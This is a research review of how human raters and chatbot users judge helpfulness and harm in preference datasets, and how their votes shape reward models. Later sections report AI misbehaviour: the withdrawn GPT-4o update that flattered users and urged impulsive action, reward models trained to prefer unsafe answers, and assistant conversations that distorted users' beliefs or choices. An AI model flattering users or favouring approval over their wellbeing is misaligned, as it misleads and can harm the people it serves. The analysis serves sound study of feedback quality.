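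The link between correctness and helpfulness ratings could be real, since a wrong answer is seldom much help. The correlation was lower, at 0.85, in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rose because almost all the newer answers were coherent, so accuracy became the main difference between good and bad answers. However, the earlier dataset had only one rater per answer, and combining several raters' scores reduces noise, which tends to raise correlations anyway.

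The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness, though, is slightly higher than real covariation alone would easily produce. If single raters agree at 0.79, the average of three raters should correlate at about 0.92 with the average of another three. Helpfulness and correctness scores with independent errors couldn't correlate more strongly than that, even if the two qualities were identical. The excess suggests that raters who overrated an answer's helpfulness also tended to overrate its correctness. This is only a hint, because the margin is small and the agreement figure is an approximate guide to rater error. A rater who missed a factual mistake would also score both qualities too high, without any halo effect. HelpSteer2's raters flagged unsafe content but did not rate harm, so the same calculation can't be done for harm.

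### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Two datasets from Peking University do have separate harm labels. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model answer provocative questions, mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming work. They built the dataset to support *Safe RLHF*, a training method that uses one model for helpfulness and another for harm.

Raters first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then saw several answers to the same question, with the safety labels attached, and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

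The instructions strictly separated the two rankings. When ranking helpfulness, raters had to ignore law, morality and even correctness, so a detailed, workable plan for a crime counted as more helpful than a vague one. When ranking harmlessness, they had to put every safe answer above every unsafe one. Under these rules, the antidepressant plan should beat the cautious answer on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, if a first-stage rater had recognised it as unsafe.

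Raters agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. The last two figures are low, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Raters would agree about 62% of the time if they typically split 75–25 on a pair of answers. The rule about safe and unsafe answers should have settled many of the harm comparisons, so raters probably disagreed mostly about pairs in which both answers had the same safety label.

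In an earlier version of the task, raters labelled safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. People disagreed about how far a wrong answer also counts as harmful, and about how a model should handle topics such as gun control. Ji and colleagues report that splitting the task and breaking harm into categories raised raters' agreement with the researchers by about 15%. Higher agreement makes the labels more consistent, but raters who all share the same halo effect will also agree with one another.

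After the split, a reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings gave safe and unsafe answers similar scores, with no significant correlation between score and safety label. Harm therefore need not affect helpfulness ratings when raters are told to ignore it and can see that someone has already dealt with it. The result is less informative about whether helpfulness affects harm judgments, which could have happened in the first stage, when a rater read a fluent answer and decided whether it was safe.

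The second dataset has more detailed labels, but its raters judged less independently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, from minor harm to harm that affects whole groups and needs a national response. Raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, and also made an overall choice. Their guidelines described safety as independent of the other qualities and often in conflict with them. But OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested labels and explained its reasoning before the raters refined their own judgments. Agreement ranged from 82% between GPT-4 and ordinary raters to 88% between project managers and researchers. These figures match or slightly exceed the BeaverTails figure for the safety label, and are well above the figures for its two rankings. Some of the agreement may come from raters accepting the same GPT-4 suggestions.

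One published example looks like spillover from harm to helpfulness. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The lawful answer is labeled safer, as expected, but also more *helpful*, even though the guidelines for helpfulness reward following the user's instructions. Efendic and colleagues' experiment also found that risk influenced perceived benefit more strongly than benefit influenced perceived risk. However, a rater could have had a legitimate reason to find the lawful answer more helpful, since the guidelines put accuracy first and the bribery advice was not very good.

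### How often the more helpful answer is the less safe one

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured different answers in 54% of pairs in a BeaverTails subset. In the original HelpSteer data, which has no harm label, at least two of the rated qualities conflicted in only 12% to 18% of pairs, depending on how many qualities they included. Much of this difference comes from the questions in each dataset. When someone asks for help with a crime, the more useful answer is usually the more dangerous one, whereas most everyday requests create no such conflict.

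The two BeaverTails labels favored different answers in 54% of pairs, close to the 50% we would expect if the labels were unrelated. If one impression had determined both labels, they should have favored the same answer in most pairs, so the raters were clearly not just repeating a single judgment. But for questions this dangerous, the true rate of conflict may well be higher than 54%, and a halo effect could have lowered the observed rate by making the more helpful of two harmful answers look safer.

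Random error would have the same effect. The agreement rates suggest that a single rater disagrees with the majority about a quarter of the time. If both labels contain that much error, a true conflict rate of 65% would appear as 54%. Only an independent measure of harm could show whether raters' mistakes favour the more helpful answer.

Such a measure would matter most where both answers are harmful, which is very common. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that the answer marked as safer was unsafe in 82% of them. Raters comparing two unsafe answers have to judge degrees of harm rather than tell a refusal from a dangerous instruction, and this leaves more room for an answer's other qualities to influence them.

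In one of these pairs, a user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal fuel. The answer labelled safer suggests where to put the plate, while the answer labelled less safe only asks whether anything would help. The label could have come from a rater who found the first answer more useful and therefore less objectionable, or from one who misread the second answer or clicked on the wrong one.

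## Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within them

If a rater bases harm ratings on a general impression, anything that changes that impression, such as the wording of a request or the rater's mood, should also change the ratings. If raters judge harm separately but hold different values, each should rate consistently but disagree with others. Researchers can look for these patterns by having the same person rate similar items more than once and having many people rate the same item.

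Neither steady nor unsteady ratings can establish whether a shared impression is influencing a rater's judgments. A rater who always favors confident plans will underrate the danger of the antidepressant plan every time, so a shared impression can produce steady ratings. Ratings may also vary because a rater notices a danger one day and misses it the next. Researchers working with rating data have tested only wording and repetition, not mood.

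### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for inconsistent ratings. In PRISM, people scored models' answers for quality. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. A program picked out pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a rater's pairs.

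By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

Raters were more consistent than either dataset suggests. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. A second count in the paper's appendix, of 43,933 PRISM pairs, gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. But PRISM participants usually scored several models' answers to one opening message, so many of these pairs probably compare different answers, which may deserve different scores.

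The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to find one request worse. For example, one request asked how a school records pupils' grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps. According to the appendix, raters scored the request expected to be worse more than 15 points higher in 27% of the rating pairs from these four. So in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater put the requests in the expected order.

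The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

| Equivalent requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
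| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One rater gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The first asked how to override the boron controls, which help restrain the nuclear reaction, and ignore the alarms. The second asked how to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. More power sounds like a benefit, so the 15-point drop in the average from the first request to the second could be a small case of perceived benefit lowering harm ratings. It could also come from raters who know nothing about boron but understand that ignoring an alarm is dangerous. With the app, the change in wording shifted many individual ratings by a lot but barely changed the average, as we would expect if it mostly added noise.

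One rater in PRISM scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This example is among the 44 exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues chose because the scores differed. They concluded that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had made up a judgment on the spot in another 14. Because the cases were chosen this way, the figures don't show how common either problem is. The scores may also depend on which other answers were on the screen.

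Raters are also inconsistent in their overall choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks were different and the repeat sample was tiny, but the comparison suggests that some disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency within each rater rather than from different values.

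### Do steadier raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. When they split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency, the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

The researchers used a different measure of inconsistency here. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They then divided this by the variance of the same rater's scores on randomly chosen groups of requests. A low ratio means that the rater scores requests on one theme more alike than requests in general.

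Part of the correlation could be an artefact of the scale. A rater whose scores average 95 can have a standard deviation of at most about 22 points, even if every score is either 0 or 100. At an average of 50, the maximum is 50 points. Dividing by the rater's own baseline partly corrects for this, because someone who scores everything near 100 also has a small baseline. The invented example below shows the effect that remains. Its two raters hold the same views, but the stricter one adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100.

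| | Milder rater | Stricter rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for four weapons requests | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90, 100, 100, 100 |
| Scores for four privacy requests | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Average score | 50 | 76 |
| Variance within weapons | 167 | 25 |
| Variance within privacy | 167 | 167 |
| Average variance of random groups of four | 857 | 598 |
| Average inconsistency ratio | 0.19 | 0.16 |

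Without the correction, the stricter rater's average variance within a theme would be 42% lower than the milder rater's. The correction reduces the difference to 18%, but the stricter rater still falsely appears steadier. With three themes like privacy and one like weapons, the bias reverses, and the stricter rater's ratio is 0.28, compared with 0.26 for the milder rater. The limit at the top of the scale could therefore have strengthened or weakened the correlation of −0.65, and only a simulation based on the real ratings could show by how much.

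The measure has a more basic problem because PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests. A rater who gives a mild question about weapons 20 and a dangerous one 90 looks inconsistent because their scores vary widely within the theme, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions weapons looks consistent and also has a higher average. The correlation might partly reflect a difference between people who judge each request and people who rate whole topics as harmful. In Ghafouri and colleagues' own statistical model, the ratio varied more between themes than between raters, which suggests that it depends heavily on the mix of requests in a theme. Age, politics, education and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the variation.

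If the correlation does reflect unreliable judgment, missed harm would explain it well. Suppose a careful rater would score four dangerous requests at 80 each. A careless rater who misses the danger in one and scores it 0 would average 60, so the same lapse makes the rater both less consistent and more lenient. A shared impression predicts this less directly, since a bad impression can raise a harm rating as easily as a good one can lower it.

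Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In a simulation described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of these two counts, 28 requests or 18.7%. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the verdict on about 11% of requests.

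Some changes were inevitable because PluriHarms contains many borderline requests and the steadier half of raters gives higher scores. No outside measure of harm shows that the steadier raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

PluriHarms also can't show whether helpfulness overrides harm, because raters judged requests and saw no answers. The instructions told them to imagine that the assistant gives a "helpful and accurate" response, which holds helpfulness fixed. The reactor example does show that harm ratings can change a lot even without an appealing answer that could explain the change.

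Raters may agree less about which answers are harmful than about which requests are. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, agreement was fairly good for requests (0.63 out of a possible 1) but much lower for answers (0.31). The two figures come from different statistics, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

### What predicts a harm rating

Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to find out why people disagree about harm. They had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from innocent to clearly dangerous, and chose 150 requests, mostly from the middle of the range. Every participant rated all 150.

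Features of the request, including its intended level of harm, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Requests involving child harm, self-harm or crime scored higher, and those involving psychological or social harm scored lower. Raters evidently took immediate, physical dangers more seriously than diffuse ones. The antidepressant plan involves a physical danger, but the request sounds like an ordinary medical question, with no obvious sign of a crime or an attack.

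Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. People who had experienced more abuse online, or used social media more, gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These effects are small, but a rater can differ reliably from others in ways a questionnaire doesn't capture. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' individual behaviour and moral values predicted safety labels better than their demographic group did.

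PluriHarms contains good evidence of such steady differences. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the whole group's average scores instead. If each person's ratings were mostly noise, their earlier scores would not have made the predictions more accurate.

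The consistent part of a person's ratings may not reflect their values, though. When GPT-4.1 first turned the 100 scores into a written description of the person's values and then predicted from that description, its average error was 23 points, so the description lost much of the useful information. Some of the lost information may have been about habits, such as a tendency to use the top of the scale.

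In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied trained raters who compared answers from HH-RLHF. Among the ten who did both the helpfulness and the harmlessness task, those who often chose "neutral" in one also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73). A rater's general reluctance to pick a side could be mistaken for a considered view that two answers are equally harmful.

### Experts and ordinary raters

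*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces DICES, a dataset in which raters judged a chatbot's answers. Its more detailed part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 American raters judged the last reply in every conversation on 16 safety questions, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work. If a rater answered yes to any question, the reply counted as unsafe for that rater.

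A safety expert also judged each conversation, and five others checked the verdict. The expert and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

If people differed only through random mistakes, the two kinds of disagreement should be closer in size. The imbalance could mean that raters missed harm, since they typically spent about two minutes on a conversation and may have lacked the experts' knowledge. But the experts also wrote rating guidelines for a living, and the questions covered political opinions and product endorsements as well as injury. The experts may therefore have applied a stricter policy to things that ordinary raters noticed but didn't mind. Raters may also have shared the impression that friendly replies were safer than they were, but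 DICES has no helpfulness ratings to test this.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026) looked for the unwritten rules behind individual DICES ratings. They used a language model to label what each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules that predicted which conversations that rater would call unsafe, and compared these rules with the experts'.

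Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were. In all three cases, two raters could agree about what the chatbot had said and still rate its harm differently.

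In a case similar to the antidepressant example, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while people with less education tended to call it safe. More educated raters may know more about the dangers of home remedies, or they may just hold chatbots to a stricter standard on medicine. One conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In PluriHarms, by contrast, more educated people gave lower harm ratings, so education doesn't always make raters stricter.

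*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race and ethnicity predicted safety ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. For instance, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

### Where raters disagree

If raters disagree mainly about answers that are both more helpful and more harmful, that would suggest they struggle to weigh helpfulness against harm. PluriHarms seems at first to fit this pattern, because harm ratings varied most for requests at intermediate to high levels of harm (0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). One of the most disputed requests was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. The answer could help a worried parent or a researcher, but someone at risk could use it to hurt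 themselves.

Ratings of borderline cases should vary more than ratings of clear ones even when helpfulness and harm don't conflict, because there is less room to disagree at the ends of a scale and people can differ about where "harmful" begins. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which analyses ratings of social media posts, raters disagreed about 48.7% of the posts. In a test sample of the disputed posts, 42.6% had split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive". The posts weren't answers to requests for help, so a conflict between helpfulness and harm can't explain the disagreement.

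Disagreements about overall choices are more relevant to preference rating. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers. Excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, raters favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by likely cause. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table leaves out a few causes.

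| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Most disputes between raters were about style or an unclear request. In MultiPref, raters disagreed more often about which of two refusals was better than about whether to refuse. When both answers are refusals, neither gives the dangerous help, so the raters are probably reacting to tone or explanation. A developer who treated every dispute over a refusal as a clash between helpfulness and harm would misread many of them.

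These figures are shares of the disputed pairs, so they don't show how often raters disagree when one answer complies and the other refuses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, of which 3,900 were disputed, and 5% of those, or 195, had one compliant answer and one refusal. If the whole dataset contains 300 such pairs, raters disagreed on 65% of them, far above the overall rate of about 39%. If it contains 1,000, they disagreed on just under 20%.

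Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models scored one answer clearly above the other when raters disagreed, much as they did when raters agreed. If raters split over a dangerous but useful answer, the reward model may therefore learn a firm preference that the raters as a group didn't have.

The harm ratings in such a pair would be the best way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose ten people compare the antidepressant answers and seven choose A. If they are making a deliberate trade-off, the seven and the three should rate A's harm about equally and differ only in how much it matters to them. If they are following an instructed priority, their harm ratings should also be about equal, but the split in their choices should shrink once everyone understands the instruction. If a shared impression explains the choice, the seven should rate A as less harmful than the three do,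 and those who like it most should give it the lowest harm ratings. If the seven didn't notice the harm, they would also rate it lower, but a note about withdrawal symptoms should bring their ratings close to those of the other three.

The lower agreement on overall choices in *Safe RLHF* is weak evidence that raters trade harm off against helpfulness. The one-sided gap between experts and ordinary raters in DICES suggests instead that raters fail to notice harm. Neither result connects a person's harm rating to how helpful that person found the answer. Testing that connection would require many people to rate the same answers for both harm and helpfulness, then rate some of them again to distinguish steady differences from lapses.

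## Votes and ratings from users of deployed assistants

People who vote between two answers on a website, or press a thumbs-up button in a chat, are also raters. They get no instructions about harm, and they have usually written the request themselves. Companies train models on their feedback, and researchers have compared it with the content of the answers. But because users almost never rate harm, researchers can more easily find out what users reward than why they reward it.

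### Finding what separates winning answers from losing ones

Researchers who study preference data usually decide in advance which features to test, such as length or flattery, and may miss others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the features instead. They applied it to seven datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a request and vote between answers from two unnamed models. They excluded requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

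The method has three steps. In the first, an existing model turns each answer in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a measure of how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret it. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Because it uses so few at a time, each feature tends to capture one recognisable difference, such as bullet points in one answer and plain paragraphs in the other. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of the quality and negative if the second does.

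In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "refuses user's request". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if these labels don't correlate with its values.

The third step estimates how each feature relates to the vote:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γd)))

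Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the votes. Including d matters because longer answers tend to win in many datasets, and refusals are usually short. Movva and colleagues then calculate a win rate by comparing the first answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature with its chance when the second answer has more.

On Chatbot Arena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so the two win rates being compared should add up to about 100%, and the gap means roughly 35% against 65%, not a drop from 50% to 19%. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to other features.

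| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature | Approximate win rate of the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% | 40% |
| Chatbot Arena | No sexual or intimate roleplay or description | −14 | 9% | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% | 43% |
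| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% | 33% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% | 72% |

### Why voters reject refusals

Voters are right to reject some refusals, because the request was harmless. Movva and colleagues therefore looked at the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In those pairs, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Pairs in which the feature was weaker are harder to interpret. The feature is present in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the 31-point figure also covers milder differences.

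Most of the examples that Movva and colleagues print are sexual or grotesque fiction. In one, a user asks for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who has apparently eaten the other passengers. A voter who asked for that story almost certainly noticed the offensive part. The voter may think that the story harms nobody, or that it is a little harmful but worth having anyway. Only the second view involves a deliberate trade-off, and a vote doesn't show which view the voter held. The vote could also reflect a shared impression, but these examples can be explained without one.

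The antidepressant plan is a different kind of case because its danger is a medical fact that the user may not know. The most relevant Arena result is the 21-point penalty for cautious, noncommittal framing, since answer B is the cautious one. In HH-RLHF, answers that deflect or express uncertainty lose as many points as answers that engage with violent or illegal requests. A voter could dislike vague answers without considering whether a more definite one is safe.

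These results are also correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out. A refusal differs from a full answer in nearly everything a user might want, and controlling for length removes only one of those differences. The feature descriptions are also rough. Avoiding sexual description was associated with a 14-point drop for Arena answers, but a separate feature, described as producing erotic content instead of refusing, made no significant difference.

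### What the contrast between datasets shows

Arena voters tend to reject refusals, and the HH-RLHF labels tend to favour them when the request is violent or illegal. The raters' instructions are an obvious explanation for the difference. Anthropic had asked its raters to judge harm in HH-RLHF's red-teaming conversations, so harm counted there. The raters for PKU-SafeRLHF, who had detailed safety guidelines, penalised harmful compliance by 34 points, about as heavily as Arena voters penalised refusal. If instructions do explain the difference, Arena voters put helpfulness first because they took that to be the task, which is a form of instructed priority.

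But the people and the requests differ too. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Arena and lower it in HH-RLHF, and instructions about harm probably don't explain that difference. Anthropic's raters wrote provocations as part of their job, while an Arena user who asks for an erotic story may well want one. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Those participants strongly preferred an informative answer to a refusal or a brief acknowledgment, but wanting a proper answer about abortion doesn't involve overlooking any harm.

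The HH-RLHF figure is also less reliable than the Arena one, because the 32 features captured only 30% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on HH-RLHF, compared with 93% on Arena. This may partly explain why answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests still won about 43% of the time in HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues found that both answers were harmful in many pairs, which may also have contributed.

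A study that gave Arena users and paid raters the same pairs of responses, with and without a question about harm, would separate the effects of instructions, people and requests. Movva and colleagues couldn't do this because they used existing votes.

### Reversing a thousand votes

A reward model learns from the votes whatever the voters' reasons. Movva and colleagues trained a small one, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the Arena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best answer to each problem. It was right on 8.9% of the safety problems; guessing would give 25%. A score so far below chance means the model had learned to favour the wrong answers.

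The researchers then swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. With all 1,000 swapped, the safety score rose to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that they report as "37%". Scores on the other problems, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The two Arena releases they drew on hold about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small share of the data caused much of the damage to safety.

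The trial shows that these votes trained the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. It can't show why people cast them, because nobody went back to ask the voters. The improved model still got more than half of the safety problems wrong, and Movva and colleagues tested the reward model's rankings without using it to train an assistant. Swapping the labels also assumes that all 1,000 refusals were justified. If a voter had rejected a needless refusal, the new label would train the model to favor needless refusals.

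The same votes affect public rankings of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores with the 1,000 votes reversed, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise its win rate against an evenly matched model from 50% to about 66%.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

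OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

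This could happen even if users' tastes stayed the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 higher. With equal weights, the frank answer leads by 0.2. If other changes halve the weight of the main signal, its penalty shrinks to 0.25, and the flattering answer leads by 0.05. Even a weak preference for flattery can be enough, and Prolific estimated from HUMAINE that the more flattering model wins only about 53% of otherwise even contests.

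Users also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery, and the company had no specific test for flattery before release. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

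OpenAI's account fits well with users not noticing harm. A user who presses thumbs-up for a supportive answer may not yet know that the encouragement was bad advice, or realise that the model encourages everyone. The account would also fit a shared impression, or a user who recognises flattery and enjoys it. Cheng and colleagues likewise found in controlled experiments that people were more willing to return to a flattering model. OpenAI has published neither harm ratings nor an estimate of how much the thumbs signal contributed, so its account isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

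In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the user discussions studied contained serious concerns about ChatGPT's flattery, including that it could validate harmful thoughts. Other users welcomed the flattery. People who discuss a chatbot's faults are probably more alert to them than those who only press a rating button, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people who pressed thumbs-up had noticed the danger.

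### When people press thumbs-up

Thumbs-up ratings may also favour flattery because of when people give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released a series of models intended to keep people chatting more. As part of this work, it trained models to predict users' reactions to an answer, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up.

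The team decided against training its chat models directly on these predictions. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model that learns from those ratings will associate pleasantries with approval, even if the user was approving of earlier help. Nie and colleagues link this to the problem with GPT-4o. If they are right, a reward model can learn to favour flattery even when the users who gave the ratings never preferred it, and none of the four explanations would apply.

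Users also tended to skip the button when the model asked a clarifying question and to press it once they had a concrete answer. An assistant might therefore get a thumbs-up for giving the plan at once, but would get none for first asking which antidepressant the patient was taking and for how long. Paid raters comparing answers side by side show a similar tendency. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised the win rate by 7 points. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of either effect in Meta's data, so it is hard to say how much of the apparent reward for flattery comes from timing.

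Meta used the thumbs-up predictions only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on paid raters. It told these raters to rank answers by how engaging they were. Their other questions changed over time, but they were always asked whether an answer refused without good reason and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Meta dealt with harm through automatic filters, separate safety data and adversarial testing. A rater who preferred the more engaging and riskier of two answers could therefore have been following instructions. This is the clearest recent case of raters being told what to prioritize, although they were told to prioritize engagement rather than helpfulness.

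### Approval before and after acting on advice

Only one large study has compared users' ratings with an assessment of how a conversation might harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgments that weren't their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their values (action distortion). Confirming a user's delusion is a severe case of reality distortion. In a typical case of action distortion, a user asks what to text a romantic partner, sends the reply word for word and comes back for the next one.

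Such conversations are rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300, value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100, and action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were far more common, and health was among the topics with the highest rates.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 judged the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion on a four-level scale from none to severe. For all three, conversations at the top two levels received a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't due only to users marking down failed computer code.

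In conversations where the user had apparently acted on the result, approval fell well below average for value judgments and actions. Some of these users regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". For reality distortion, approval stayed above average even when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

This looks like a natural version of the test in which a researcher points out the harm. People approve of the advice until its consequences show them what was wrong with it, and those who never find out continue to approve. We would expect both results if people approved because they hadn't noticed the harm. A patient who gives the antidepressant plan a thumbs-up tonight also rates it before any withdrawal symptoms begin, and a paid rater who compares the two answers never learns what happened to the patient.

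The comparison is weaker than a real test because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not follow the same users from approval to regret. They also counted expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values, which partly builds low ratings into the definition. Users chose which conversations to rate, and each rating covered a whole conversation, with no alternative answer for comparison.

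High approval doesn't necessarily mean that users missed something. Most of them had asked for a verdict or a script, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others. A user who knowingly and gladly hands over a decision has made a deliberate trade-off. The classifier also measured only the potential for harm, so some of these conversations may have helped the user without doing any harm.

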